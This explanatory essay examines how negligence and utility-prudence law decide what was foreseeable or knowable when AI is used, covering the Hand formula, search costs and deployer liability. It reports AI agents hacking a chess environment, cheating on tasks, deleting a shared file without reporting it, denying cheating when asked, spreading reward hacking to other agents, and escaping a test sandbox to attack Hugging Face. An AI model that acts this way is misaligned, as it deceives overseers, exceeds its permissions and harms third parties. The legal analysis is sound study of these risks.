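A reviewer who sets the outcome aside must still decide which facts the decision-maker was responsible for knowing. "Known or knowable" covers three layers of information. In the idle power plant example, suppose the steelworks' owner had already planned to close it when the electric company decided to build the plant.

- **Actual knowledge** is what the people making the decision knew. The company's planning director had heard about the closure from a friend at the steelworks.
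- **Unread material** is information the company held but the decision-makers had not read. A letter mentioning the closure was in the billing department's files.
- **Discoverable facts** are those the company did not hold but would have found by reasonable inquiry. The owner had announced the closure in its annual report.

If the owner had kept the plan secret, it would belong to none of these layers, and a reviewer should judge the decision as if the plan did not exist.

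Actual knowledge counts even when an ordinary manager would not have had it. Berz (2026) notes in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that English courts hold defendants to any relevant knowledge they have beyond the ordinary. The other two layers need a limit, because no company can read everything it holds or search every outside source.

Courts do not always separate what managers knew from what they should have known. In *Philadelphia Electric Co. v. Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission*, Crumlish (1988) reviewed the disallowance of about $58 million that the company had spent on replacement power. Crumlish first says that a commission must judge by what managers "knew or should have known", but later tells the commission to consider only the facts known to the company at the time.

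The choice of wording could have decided one of the disputes. Leaking gaskets had kept the Peach Bottom 2 reactor shut for an extra 40 hours, and the commission found that the company should have expected the leak because it had had a similar problem at Peach Bottom 3. Crumlish sent the finding back for reconsideration while conceding that it did not look invalid on its face. Under the wider wording, which matches the usual prudence test, the problem at Peach Bottom 3 was a warning about Peach Bottom 2. The narrower wording would let the company answer that nobody had made the connection, which would protect a company that ignored its own files.

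### How much inquiry is reasonable

The Hand formula, which the jurors in the Duluth experiment applied to a flood, also limits the duty to inquire. It comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, about a barge loaded with flour. The barge broke loose in New York harbour in January 1944 and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier, so nobody noticed the leak.

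With P for the probability of an accident, L for the resulting loss and B for the burden of adequate precautions, Judge Learned Hand's test for negligence is:

B < P × L

Hand put no figures on the three variables. The court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, and made it bear a third of the loss from the sinking. The formula has applied to inquiry from the start, because the precaution the owner failed to take was having someone there who would have discovered the problem.

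For a search, B is its cost and P is the chance that it averts the loss. P depends on whether there is something to find, whether the search would find it, and whether the discovery would come in time to make a difference. Suppose a company is about to order a part whose failure would cost $10,000. There is a 2 percent chance that the part has a defect someone has already reported, an 80 percent chance that a search would turn up the report, and a 62.5 percent chance that the company could then avoid the loss. Multiplying these gives a P of 1 percent, so the search is worth 0.01 × $10,000, or $100. If a clerk can do it for $50, a reasonable manager would order it, and whatever it would have found was knowable.

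Now suppose an AI system can do the same search for $1. The manager should have ordered this search even at the higher price, but the lower price makes some searches with less chance of success worth ordering too. A $50 search is worth making only if it has more than a 0.5 percent chance of averting the loss, while a $1 search needs only more than a 0.01 percent chance. In the table, each chance covers only losses that the searches above it would not avert.

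| Where to search | Chance of averting the loss | Expected benefit | Worth $50? | Worth $1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's recall notices | 1% | $100 | Yes | Yes |
| Other buyers' complaints | 0.4% | $40 | No | Yes |
| Court filings | 0.1% | $10 | No | Yes |
| Foreign trade magazines | 0.03% | $3 | No | Yes |
| Posts by the maker's employees | 0.005% | $0.50 | No | No |

The manager is responsible for knowing what is in the recall notices if a search costs $50, and what is in the first four sources if it costs $1, even though the facts in those sources are the same at either price.

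The same applies to unread material. At $1 a page, having a person read and summarise an archive of 1.5 million pages, like the one on Shoreham, would cost $1.5 million. If an AI system could do it for a cent a page, the cost would be $15,000, which is small compared with a project worth billions.

Some facts are not knowable even when search is cheap, because someone has to check the results. If three in ten searches produce a false lead that takes $100 of staff time to rule out, the expected cost of each search is $31, and only the first two searches in the table are still worth making.

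Hindsight also makes searches look cheaper than they were. A reviewer who knows about the defect can think of the one question that would have revealed it. Beforehand, the manager might have faced 400 equally promising questions that together had a 1 percent chance of averting a $10,000 loss. Asking them all at $1 each would have cost $400 for an expected benefit of $100. The reviewer therefore has to count the cost of every search that looked equally promising at the time, including those that would have found nothing.

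### When declining to use AI is unreasonable

If an AI search was worth its cost, a manager who refused to use it seems to have been at fault. The closest precedent is *The T.J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932), in which two tugs were towing coal barges to New York in March 1928. They passed a harbour of refuge in fair weather, ran into a gale the next day, and each lost a barge. The government weather bureau had broadcast a forecast of strong winds on the evening they passed the harbour. The masters missed it because the only radios aboard were their own and did not work.

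Only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner had followed ordinary practice. Hand held it liable anyway, because an entire trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and it gave crews warnings they could get no other way. There was also good evidence that the forecast would have changed the decision. Four other tows had taken shelter, partly because of a milder forecast that morning, and one of the two masters testified that he would have done the same if he had heard the evening report. A critic of a manager who declined to use AI should likewise have to show that the tool was available, cheap and dependable enough, that it would have supplied the missing fact, and that the fact would have changed the decision.

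*Tort Law as a Public Good* (Hemel 2016) suggests one reason why whole industries are slow to adopt precautions. Finding out whether a precaution is worth its cost takes money, and the answer may not be worth that much to any single firm. An industry's failure to use a new search tool is therefore weak evidence that the tool was not worth using.

Ordinary people seem to give common practice much more weight. In four experiments reported in *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, Jaeger (2021) found that laypeople's judgments of whether conduct was reasonable consistently depended on what other people did and never on whether a precaution was worth its cost. A jury might therefore excuse a manager for ignoring a useful AI tool that competitors also ignored. A commission that must give reasons for its orders is easier to hold to a comparison of costs and benefits.

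Professional practice also matters a good deal in English law. In 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The statement's test is whether a reasonable professional of comparable rank and specialism would have used AI for the task. Courts would apply it using professional guidance and expert evidence about what competent colleagues do. The statement's examples include a solicitor who fails to advise a client to consider an AI tool for reviewing large volumes of documents, as reported in Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*, and a radiologist who fails to use an AI system, as mentioned by the law firm Mills & Reeve.

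The statement is not law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. It also gives a good reason not to use some tools: a solicitor who puts a client's confidential papers into an insecure AI system very probably breaches a duty to that client, and the harm from exposing them far exceeds the $1 price of a search.

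Berz argues that a doctor has a duty to use an AI system only after the relevant institutions have endorsed it and the doctor knows enough about it to make an informed judgment. Better average results do not create that duty on their own, even for a system like Microsoft's, which reached up to 85 percent accuracy on a set of case studies where experienced doctors scored less than a quarter of that. Michael Froomkin and colleagues, whom Berz quotes, predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would come to require the use of demonstrably superior machines in some areas of diagnosis.

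Berz's objection is strongest when a person has to trust an AI system's conclusion without being able to check it. It is weaker when the system only finds a document, because a manager who receives a page reference can read the page. A manager can therefore have a duty to search with AI well before having any duty to follow its advice.

### Running an old decision through a newer model

Burns and colleagues warned against judging an old decision with a later computer model, and AI makes that error much easier to commit. Suppose a company approved a project in 2024 after an AI system had read the engineering reports. In 2026 a reviewer gives the same reports to a newer system, which immediately points out a fatal flaw. This shows that the reports contained evidence of the flaw, but not that a reasonable manager would have found it in 2024. The newer system may also have learned about the project's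 failure from its training data.

A fairer test uses the version of the AI system that the company had, the same documents, and the questions a careful manager would have asked. The reviewer should run the test many times, because AI systems can give different answers to the same question. If the flaw shows up in 90 of 100 runs, it was easy to find, but if it shows up in only two, a company that ran the system once would probably have missed it through no fault of its own.

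A company's AI system should be compared with the systems that a careful company with similar resources and similar sums at stake would have used when the decision was made. If the test considered only the company's own system, a company could protect itself by choosing a poor one. Burns and colleagues reported that many commissions would not find a company imprudent for building too much capacity if it had used state-of-the-art forecasting methods. But the fact that a better AI system was on sale isn't enough to fault a company, because that system may have been released only a week earlier, or the company may have had sound security reasons for not using it.

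Newer models can still be useful in a review. Burns and colleagues distinguished a prudence investigation from a management audit, which measures a company's decisions against current standards to improve future ones. Hindsight is appropriate in such an audit, so a company can usefully run all its old decisions through the latest model. In a prudence investigation, an investigator can use a newer model to find a passage in a large file, then ask whether people with the tools of the time would have found it.

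### What an AI system "knew"

The three layers describe what people and organisations know. An AI system holds information differently. Some is spread across the numbers adjusted in training, some is in documents that users supply, and some may be in the records of other AI systems working alongside it. It is more useful to ask whether the organisation using the system could have obtained a fact with reasonable effort, because asking whether the system "knew" the fact rarely settles whether it was knowable.

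Suppose the electric company had an AI system prepare its demand forecast. The training data included a magazine article about the steelworks' troubles, but the forecast did not mention them. The company did not hold the article in any ordinary sense, since it normally cannot read a model's training data, and a model cannot reproduce everything it was trained on. The troubles were therefore at most a discoverable fact. They were knowable through the model if an ordinary question, such as whether any large customer might close, would usually have produced them. If the model mentions them only when a question already names them, a reviewer who treats that answer as proof they were knowable is using hindsight. A reasonable search might also have found the published article without the model.

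A company is harder to excuse if it gave the system a 600-page study of the local economy with a clear warning about the steelworks on page 412. The study went unread, but the company itself had picked it out as relevant. If an employee had skimmed the study and missed the warning, the company could not say that the warning was unknowable, and handing the reading to an AI system should not improve its position. Asking about each large customer separately, or having someone read the chapter on heavy industry, would have taken little effort compared with the billions of dollars at stake. The company would have a better defense if the warning had been a single ambiguous figure in an appendix.

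A company may also divide work among several AI agents. Suppose one agent handles customers' letters and reads that the steelworks will close, while another orders turbines for the new plant without receiving that information. If the company were judged only by what the second agent knew, it could avoid responsibility by splitting up its work. Because the company arranged the team, it should be judged by whether a reasonable arrangement would have passed the message on. Burns and colleagues listed similar questions that investigators of nuclear projects usually asked about people, including whether senior officers received enough information and whether news of budget overruns reached the project's managers. The company may still have acted reasonably if the letter arrived seconds before the order, or if a confidentiality rule kept the agents apart. Sending every message to every agent would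 also bury the important ones.

That problem already arises with automatic alerts. Suppose a utility's monitoring system produces 10,000 alerts a month, of which five are genuine. Acting on a genuine alert prevents a $10,000 loss, and checking an alert by hand costs $20. Checking them all would therefore cost $200,000 a month to prevent $50,000 in losses. Although the five warnings are on the company's computers, a reasonable manager would not have every alert checked by hand to find them.

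An AI filter could change that. If it costs 10 cents an alert and passes on 200, including four of the five genuine ones, the company spends $1,000 on filtering and $4,000 on checking to prevent $40,000 in losses. Those four warnings are now knowable, but the fifth is not unless a reasonable company would have had a better filter. A reviewer should also ask why there were so many alerts. A company that left its monitoring system badly adjusted for years can't use the resulting confusion as an excuse.

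### Deliberate ignorance

Any standard based on knowledge can reward people for not looking. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a component is defective. An inspection costs $50 and would reveal the defect, a repair costs $1,000, and a failure would cost customers $10,000. A company that inspects expects to spend $50 + 0.02 × $1,000, or $70. If it doesn't inspect, customers face an expected loss of 0.02 × $10,000, or $200, so inspection is worthwhile. But if reviewers count only actual knowledge, a company that never inspects is never at fault, and it saves the $70 while its customers bear the expected loss of $200.

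The usual reply is a duty to inquire, which treats the company as if it had made the inspection. In an economic analysis, *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, Shavell (1992) found that people obtain the right amount of information, and then take the right amount of care, when negligence rules require them to obtain that information or judge them as if they had. Other negligence rules can lead to too much or too little of both.

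The duty to inquire works only if reviewers enforce it often enough. If they always hold the company responsible for a failure that an inspection would have prevented, skipping the inspection has an expected cost of $200, so the company spends the $70. If they do so only some of the time, that expected cost falls in proportion, and below 35 percent skipping the inspection is cheaper again. If AI cuts the cost of the inspection to $1, the company expects to spend $21 and the threshold falls to 10.5 percent. Cheaper inspections therefore make the duty easier to enforce as well as broader.

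Enforcement is difficult because a reviewer often has to guess what an inquiry would have found, and hindsight can bias the guess. In the case of the tugs, there was no need to guess, because the weather bureau's broadcast showed exactly what a working radio would have received. When the inquiry would have involved an AI, reviewers can sometimes test the version available at the time and measure the result instead of guessing.

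The duty works better against managers who suspect the truth and avoid confirming it. Their suspicion is actual knowledge, and it raises P in the Hand formula. Suppose a search has a 1 percent chance of averting a $10,000 loss, and a rumour raises that chance to 20 percent. The search is then worth $2,000 instead of $100, and a manager who tells staff not to run it has no excuse based on cost. The same applies to someone who turns off an AI system's warnings, or words questions to it narrowly so that its answers won't mention a problem. These are also decisions that a commission can review.

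The duty can't remove every advantage of ignorance, because it ends when further searching is no longer worthwhile. A company that searches further and finds a faint warning must respond to it, which puts it at a disadvantage to a rival that stopped earlier. A commission can reduce this disadvantage by accepting a reasoned decision not to act, but juries may be less understanding. Jaeger cites experiments by Kip Viscusi in which laypeople often awarded punitive damages against companies that had explicitly weighed costs against benefits. A careful note explaining why a risk was not worth pursuing could therefore hurt the company that wrote it.

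## Whether an AI system's errors were foreseeable

Before a company uses an AI system, it can usually learn only how often the system makes a given kind of error. Suppose the electric company plans to have an AI agent handle 1,000 maintenance jobs a month, and tests show that the agent cheats on 0.8 percent of jobs, for instance by closing one without running the required check. If the jobs are independent, the chance of a month with no cheating is 0.992 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.03 percent. The company can be almost certain that the agent will cheat, and should expect about eight cases a month, but it can't tell in advance which jobs will be affected. If one of these cases leads to a fire, the company could have foreseen that kind of error but not that particular one.

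Selbst (2020) explained in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* that courts in negligence cases ask whether a reasonable person could have foreseen the category of harm, the risk or the person injured, but not the exact way the injury happened. A driver who speeds past a school can foresee hitting a child without knowing which child it will be. Since almost anything is foreseeable in some sense, judges also have to decide how likely a harm must be before a reasonable person would take it into account.

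By this standard, most errors by AI systems that advise people are foreseeable. A wrong diagnosis from an AI system injures a patient in the same ways as a wrong diagnosis from a doctor. Selbst gave the example of AlphaGo, a program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. One of its moves was so strange that an expert took it for a mistake, but it was still a move in Go. Selbst wrote that the program flipping the board when it was about to lose would have been a different sort of surprise.

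*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research told OpenAI's o3 model to win at chess against a program it could not beat. The model never won a normal game, but in 88 percent of runs it hacked the game's environment, for example by editing the file that stored the board. Anyone who knew of such results could foresee that an AI agent might break the rules to reach its goal.

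### Selbst's argument that nobody may be at fault

Foreseeing a kind of error doesn't make people negligent unless they could have done something about it. Selbst argued that users of AI often can't. He was writing about systems that make recommendations to a person, such as a doctor or financial adviser, and his argument runs as follows:

1. A person is negligent only if taking more care would have prevented the harm.
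2. People use these systems mainly because they find patterns that people can't find for themselves.
3. A user therefore often can't tell, at the time, whether a particular recommendation is wrong.
4. Whether the user acted reasonably then depends on the decision to use the system at all. That decision may well be reasonable if the system makes fewer errors than people do.
5. If it was reasonable to use the system, it can't be unreasonable to miss an error that no user could have detected.

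A court must hold the user responsible either for every error or for none. Holding the user responsible for every error is strict liability, which means responsibility for harm whether or not anyone acted unreasonably. Selbst expected courts to avoid strict liability and to treat the errors as unforeseeable in practice.

Suppose doctors working alone miss a disease in 20 of every 1,000 patients, and 10 of those mistakes are careless, so 10 patients can recover damages. If an AI system cuts the number of missed cases to 8, but no doctor could have detected those 8 errors, far fewer patients suffer, but none of those who do can recover damages.

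The argument depends most on users being unable to detect errors. Selbst accepted that users can detect some systems' errors. If a car's vision system mistakes a bus for open road, anyone watching can see the error. But when a system recommends a treatment tailored to one patient, and the patient gets worse, nobody can rerun events to learn whether another treatment would have been better.

Some systems show users which factors they relied on, which can reveal an error. In a study by Rich Caruana and colleagues, a model trained on a hospital's records learned that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, probably because these patients sought help early and received emergency treatment. But a doctor who saw that the model was treating asthma as protective would know to overrule it. Selbst pointed out that if the model had instead linked pneumonia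 to skin cancer, the doctor would not know whether to believe it.

Selbst also saw a way for negligence law to recover. If users learned which cases a system tends to get wrong, a careful user would know when to distrust it. Staff in the Duke hospital system had begun to develop this kind of intuition about an AI system for detecting sepsis. Selbst had doubts about whether this would happen widely, because companies kept their systems' failures secret, the same system might fail differently in different places, and the technology might change before courts had learned anything about it. To speed up this learning, he suggested a public collection of AI failures.

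### What published error rates change

Secrecy is less of an obstacle in 2026, because outside organisations now test AI systems and publish the results. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security startup Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8 percent, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating includes crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

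These rates weaken the step in Selbst's argument that treats whether to use AI as the user's only choice. A deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system to use, also chooses the model, the tasks and the checks. Suppose cheating on a maintenance job costs the electric company $2,000 on average, and a technician can reliably detect it for $30 a job. With a model that cheats on 0.8 percent of jobs, the expected loss is $16 a job, so the check isn't worth its cost. At 18.6 percent, the expected loss is $372, so skipping the check is unreasonable on every job, even if nobody can predict which one will cause a fire.

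A company would have trouble defending its choice of the second model if the first cost about the same and did the work as well. It could not have judged the risk from the models' capability, because the UK AI Security Institute found no relation between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, according to CyberScoop.

Agents' errors are also often easier to detect than a wrong prediction about a patient. A technician can look up whether a file is missing or a check was run, but asking the agent is a poor substitute for looking. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the five leading models the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks would not admit to cheating when asked.

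The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they don't have the answer. Its guessing rate is the percentage of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Suppose an electric company picks a model because it rarely cheats, and the model's guessing rate turns out to be 60 percent. A low cheating rate doesn't guarantee a low guessing rate, so a deployer who had read only one of these results would have a poor idea of the model's reliability.

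A guessing rate of 60 percent applies only to questions the model lacks the information to answer, so it isn't the share of all answers that are wrong. If the company asks 1,000 questions and the model has the information to answer 900, it will guess on 60 of the other 100. If the questions are harder and it has the information to answer only 500, it will guess on 300. A deployer who had read the figure could foresee that the model would invent some facts, more often on obscure subjects, though not which answers would be false. It could reasonably have decided to check only the answers about little-known suppliers.

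Published rates thus bring many, but not all, of the cases Selbst worried about back within negligence law. In the maintenance example, a company that chose the best model and reasonably skipped the $30 check would still have about eight cases of cheating a month. Nobody would be at fault for them, and who should pay for the harm is a separate question.

### Why a deployer's own rate may differ

The date of a figure matters as much as its size. Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December 2026, so a reviewer can't fault a company that chose a model in November for not consulting it. A rate for one version of a model also doesn't necessarily apply to the next.

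Researchers can also count cheating in several ways. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes how the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without special instructions, the models passed in 41.5 percent of attempts but passed honestly in only 26.1 percent. They therefore passed by cheating in 15.4 percent of all attempts, or 37.1 percent of passes, which is the figure Kouremetis highlights. In an earlier audit, the U.S. standards agency NIST had found cheating in 0.3 percent of its logs from the same set of tasks. A deployer who had read only the audit would have expected far less cheating than one who had read Kouremetis, so a reviewer should ask which results were available and whether anyone had reason to doubt them.

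Small samples add to the uncertainty. One model in that experiment never cheated when given no special instructions, but it made only 23 attempts. A model that cheats 12 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of not cheating in 23 attempts.

The experiment also shows that a company relying on a written ban on cheating could have foreseen that the ban would sometimes fail. The strictest instructions, which listed banned actions and threatened automatic failure, reduced the overall tendency to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and instructions made four models cheat more.

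An average can hide a high risk in particular cases. A model that always cheated in two of Gray Swan's 25 scenarios and never in the other 23 would score 8.0 percent. A deployer whose work resembled those two scenarios would face a far higher risk than the score suggests, and other deployers would face almost none. Selbst gives a similar example, in which a diagnostic system improves results much more for men than for women, but its maker has tested only its overall accuracy. The doctor who uses it can't know that a female patient faces a higher risk of error.

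The tests may also involve lower-stakes work than the deployer has planned for the system. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reported the view that such cheating signals worse problems when the stakes are higher. If that is right, a power company that learns of the cheating has been warned, but it still lacks a usable estimate of the risk.

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. If it recognised 90 percent of the scenarios and never cheated in those, a measured rate of 0.8 percent would correspond to 8 percent in ordinary work, where nothing looks like a test. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private to keep them out of training data, but a model might still recognise that an unfamiliar scenario is a test. A deployer can partly guard against this by checking a random sample of the agent's real work. After a few months, the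 deployer will have a better estimate of the cheating rate in its own use than any published figure.

### Agents that learn to cheat from each other

Most published rates describe an agent working alone, whereas companies increasingly use agents in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how much this difference matters in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to get round the tests, and to report any task that could not be completed as specified. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it wrote code designed to pass the faulty test.

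Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' work, in which an automatic check labelled each submission accepted or rejected. When the record showed that a teammate had cheated and the check had accepted the result, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated too. When the record contained only honest work, 4 percent cheated.

A deployer who relies on the solo rate can badly underestimate cheating in a team. If ten agents each have a 7 percent chance of cheating, the deployer would expect an average of 0.7 cheating agents. But there is a 52 percent chance that at least one will cheat (1 − 0.93^10). If the check accepts that agent's work and the others see it before their next attempt, 94 percent of them will cheat too. By this rough calculation, the average rises to about 4.9 cheating agents.

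Rejecting cheating work discouraged other agents from cheating less than one might expect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheating attempts, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better, especially when the check had not yet accepted any cheating.

The result doesn't apply equally to every team. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they don't show how often one would arise in ordinary work. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. One model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

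Even so, the experiments change what deployers can foresee. Before late 2026, a company that estimated cheating in a team by multiplying the solo rate by the number of agents might have made a reasonable mistake, although Vaid cites a few studies from earlier that year in which cheating passed between agents. A company setting up a large team now should test the team as a whole. It should also check what its agents can see of each other's work, since one sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 solo agents to cheat.

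### California's suit against OpenAI

The difference between foreseeing a kind of error and foreseeing a particular one is at issue in a lawsuit against OpenAI. In July 2026, AI agents that the company was testing escaped an environment that was meant to be isolated and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November.

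The state alleges in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It says that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from models during experiments, and that it ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. According to the state, OpenAI itself says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also says that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

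OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework to identify when agents depart from their instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

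An unprecedented attack can still be foreseeable, because the developer (the organisation that builds an AI system) may have had good reason to expect something like it. Pusateri's reply could even help the state on this point if every major laboratory had identified the problem before July, since the risk would then have been known. If they identified it only afterwards, the reply helps OpenAI.

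In a review limited to what OpenAI could have known, the state's most important allegation would be that agents had already escaped in the weeks before the attack. If that is true, OpenAI either knew its containment was failing or had unread evidence of it in its own records. OpenAI's long-standing public warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks are weaker evidence, because they show that it knew of a general danger but not of a fault in this environment. Of the 80 losses of control, only those before the attack bear on what was foreseeable in July, though later ones may still justify an order to change how the company works.

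A judgment in California's case against OpenAI may not settle the question of foreseeability for negligence law. The state is suing under its unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, and wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices at issue. A judge could decide much of the case on whether OpenAI misled the public or endangers it now, without deciding what a reasonable developer would have foreseen before the attack.

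### When a first failure becomes foreseeable for everyone else

Another developer running similar tests on its own agents in the summer of 2026 could have known about the chess experiment by June. It could also have known of real cases in which agents overstepped their instructions, because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had been collecting them for a risk report covering February and March. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* now lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception. From this evidence, the developer could have foreseen that agents might break the rules of a test, but foreseeing an attack on an outside company would have taken some imagination.

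That changed on 21 July, when OpenAI announced the break-in. The same month, the UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all the institute's capability evaluations. On 7 August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that agents using Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions online during a British test. After that, no developer could reasonably treat the problem as unique to OpenAI.

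Under the Hand formula, a single incident can be enough to make a new precaution necessary. Suppose an escape would cause $50 million of damage and a more secure test environment would cost $20,000 per test. The extra security is worth buying if the chance of an escape is above 0.04 percent. A developer that reasonably put the chance at 0.01 percent before the incident would expect to lose $5,000 per test, and could do without the extra security. If news of the incident raises a reasonable estimate to 0.1 percent, the expected loss becomes $50,000 and the developer needs it. A reviewer who applied the 0.1 percent figure to a test held in June, before the news, would be using hindsight.

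In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin proposes a more formal rule. Deployers would have to report major failures and near misses to a central database. Once a risk had appeared there often enough, it would count as known, and developers could no longer plead ignorance of it. Reviewers could then look up the date when the risk became known. But the number of reports required should depend on how serious the harm is. A hundred reports of misspelled invoices might not justify any precaution, while one report of an agent attacking another company could justify expensive ones.

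Developers also need time to respond. A company can read an announcement the same day, but it may need weeks to rebuild a test environment. Until the technical details are public, it may not know what to fix. A failure therefore becomes foreseeable before every reasonable company would have prevented a repeat. The wider duty to stop a failing system covers whether a developer should suspend its tests in the meantime.

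The date also differs between companies. A developer that tests agents on cybersecurity tasks should hear of such an attack within hours, whereas a utility that uses an agent to schedule repairs might reasonably take longer and conclude that the attack has little bearing on its own system. The date comes earliest for a company with relevant incidents in its own records, just as the leaking gaskets at Peach Bottom 3 were a warning to the owner of Peach Bottom 2. If that company keeps its near misses secret, other developers may have no warning until a similar error causes harm.

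## Which decision is judged and against what standard of conduct

Several people and organisations usually contribute to a harm that involves AI, and each acts at a different time with different information. Suppose that in August an electric company puts an AI agent in charge of unpaid bills. The agent can cut off most customers by itself through their smart meters. If a customer has sent in a medical certificate, which protects people who rely on electrical equipment at home, the agent can only recommend disconnection, and a clerk decides. In October the agent misreads the expiry date on a handwritten certificate as 2021 instead of 2027. The clerk accepts its recommendation to disconnect, and the customer's dialysis machine stops.

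Burns and colleagues held that only decisions can be prudent or imprudent, and this harm followed from at least five of them.

| Decision | What the decision-maker knew or could have known | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The developer releases the system in March | Tests on typed documents showed a 1 percent error rate. The developer had not tested handwriting, and told buyers so. | Reasonable |
| The company chooses the system and sets its permissions in July | It had the developer's warning and knew that some of its certificates were handwritten, but ran no test on them. | Choosing the system was reasonable, but letting it read handwritten certificates was not |
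| A supervisor lets the agent continue at the end of August | The agent had made 16 errors in 1,000 decisions, where the supervisor expected 10. Nobody had passed on the warning. | Reasonable |
| The clerk accepts the recommendation in October | The clerk saw the agent's summary but not the certificate, and had 30 seconds. | Reasonable |
| The agent recommends disconnection | It had a scan that a careful clerk would have read correctly. | Worse than a careful clerk |

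The developer, the clerk and the company are each judged on their own conduct. If the developer had found the problem with handwriting and kept quiet, the developer would be at fault and the company might not be. If the clerk had opened the certificate and approved the disconnection anyway, the clerk would be at fault, but that would not excuse the company for skipping the test. Federal regulators similarly judged New England Power on its own choices in Pilgrim II and refused to hold it responsible for its partner's imprudence.

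The consultants who examined the Zimmer nuclear plant also separated levels of responsibility. According to Burns and colleagues, the consultants rated top management on its policies and middle management on its control of schedules, quality and costs. They treated specific incidents on the site as signs of how well the managers had done. An AI agent's individual errors resemble those incidents, but an error is a sign of bad management only if better management would probably have prevented it, because even a well-run system with a 1 percent error rate will make mistakes.

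Whether a reviewer judges a standing policy or each daily choice made under it can settle a case. *In re Review of the Power-Purchase-Agreement Rider of Ohio Power Company* (Fischer, 2026), a unanimous Ohio Supreme Court decision, concerns the "must-run" policy at the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation's two coal plants, this time in 2018 and 2019. Consumer and manufacturers' groups said that a reasonable operator would have compared market prices with running costs every day. The plants' operator made that daily comparison for only one of its 11 units, and Ohio Power's customers paid $74.5 million in charges. The state's commission judged the standing policy instead of each day's choice. As in the case about 2020, it accepted that sparing the units from frequent stops could justify running them at a loss for a while. An environmental group objected that if the units could not follow the market,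 the real question was whether to run them at all.

The court upheld the commission because there was evidence on both sides. An AI agent's permissions are also a standing policy. No one at the electric company decides each disconnection individually, so a reviewer should judge the agent's permission to disconnect customers by all the cases it was likely to cover, not only by the one that ended badly.

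### The continuing duty to stop

A standing policy can also become unreasonable after it begins. Iowa's utility commission wrote in 1983 that management is "under a continuing duty to reevaluate the prudency of its decisions". It is hard to identify the date by which a reasonable manager would have stopped. Burns and colleagues describe how Idaho's commission chose that date for Pioneer, a coal plant that never received permission to build. The first public hearing, on 13 January 1975, showed the company that its application faced opposition. The commission held that after that date the company could reasonably spend money on the application but not on construction, and it disallowed $11.9 million of the $14.1 million spent.

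Other commissions were more lenient. Michigan's found that Detroit Edison had acted prudently when it resumed its Greenwood nuclear project in 1978 after a suspension of several years. Demand had grown more slowly than the company had forecast in 1971, but its planners still expected to need the plant, and the commission would not substitute its own judgment for theirs.

The Ohio Supreme Court's *City of Cincinnati v. Public Utilities Commission* (1993) shows how to judge a decision to change plans. In 1969 three utilities agreed to build the Zimmer nuclear plant. In November 1982 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission halted all safety-related construction, and in January 1984 the owners gave up on nuclear power and agreed to try to convert the plant to coal. The court recounts that a 1985 settlement barred them from charging customers for $861 million of their investment but left open whether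 the conversion was prudent.

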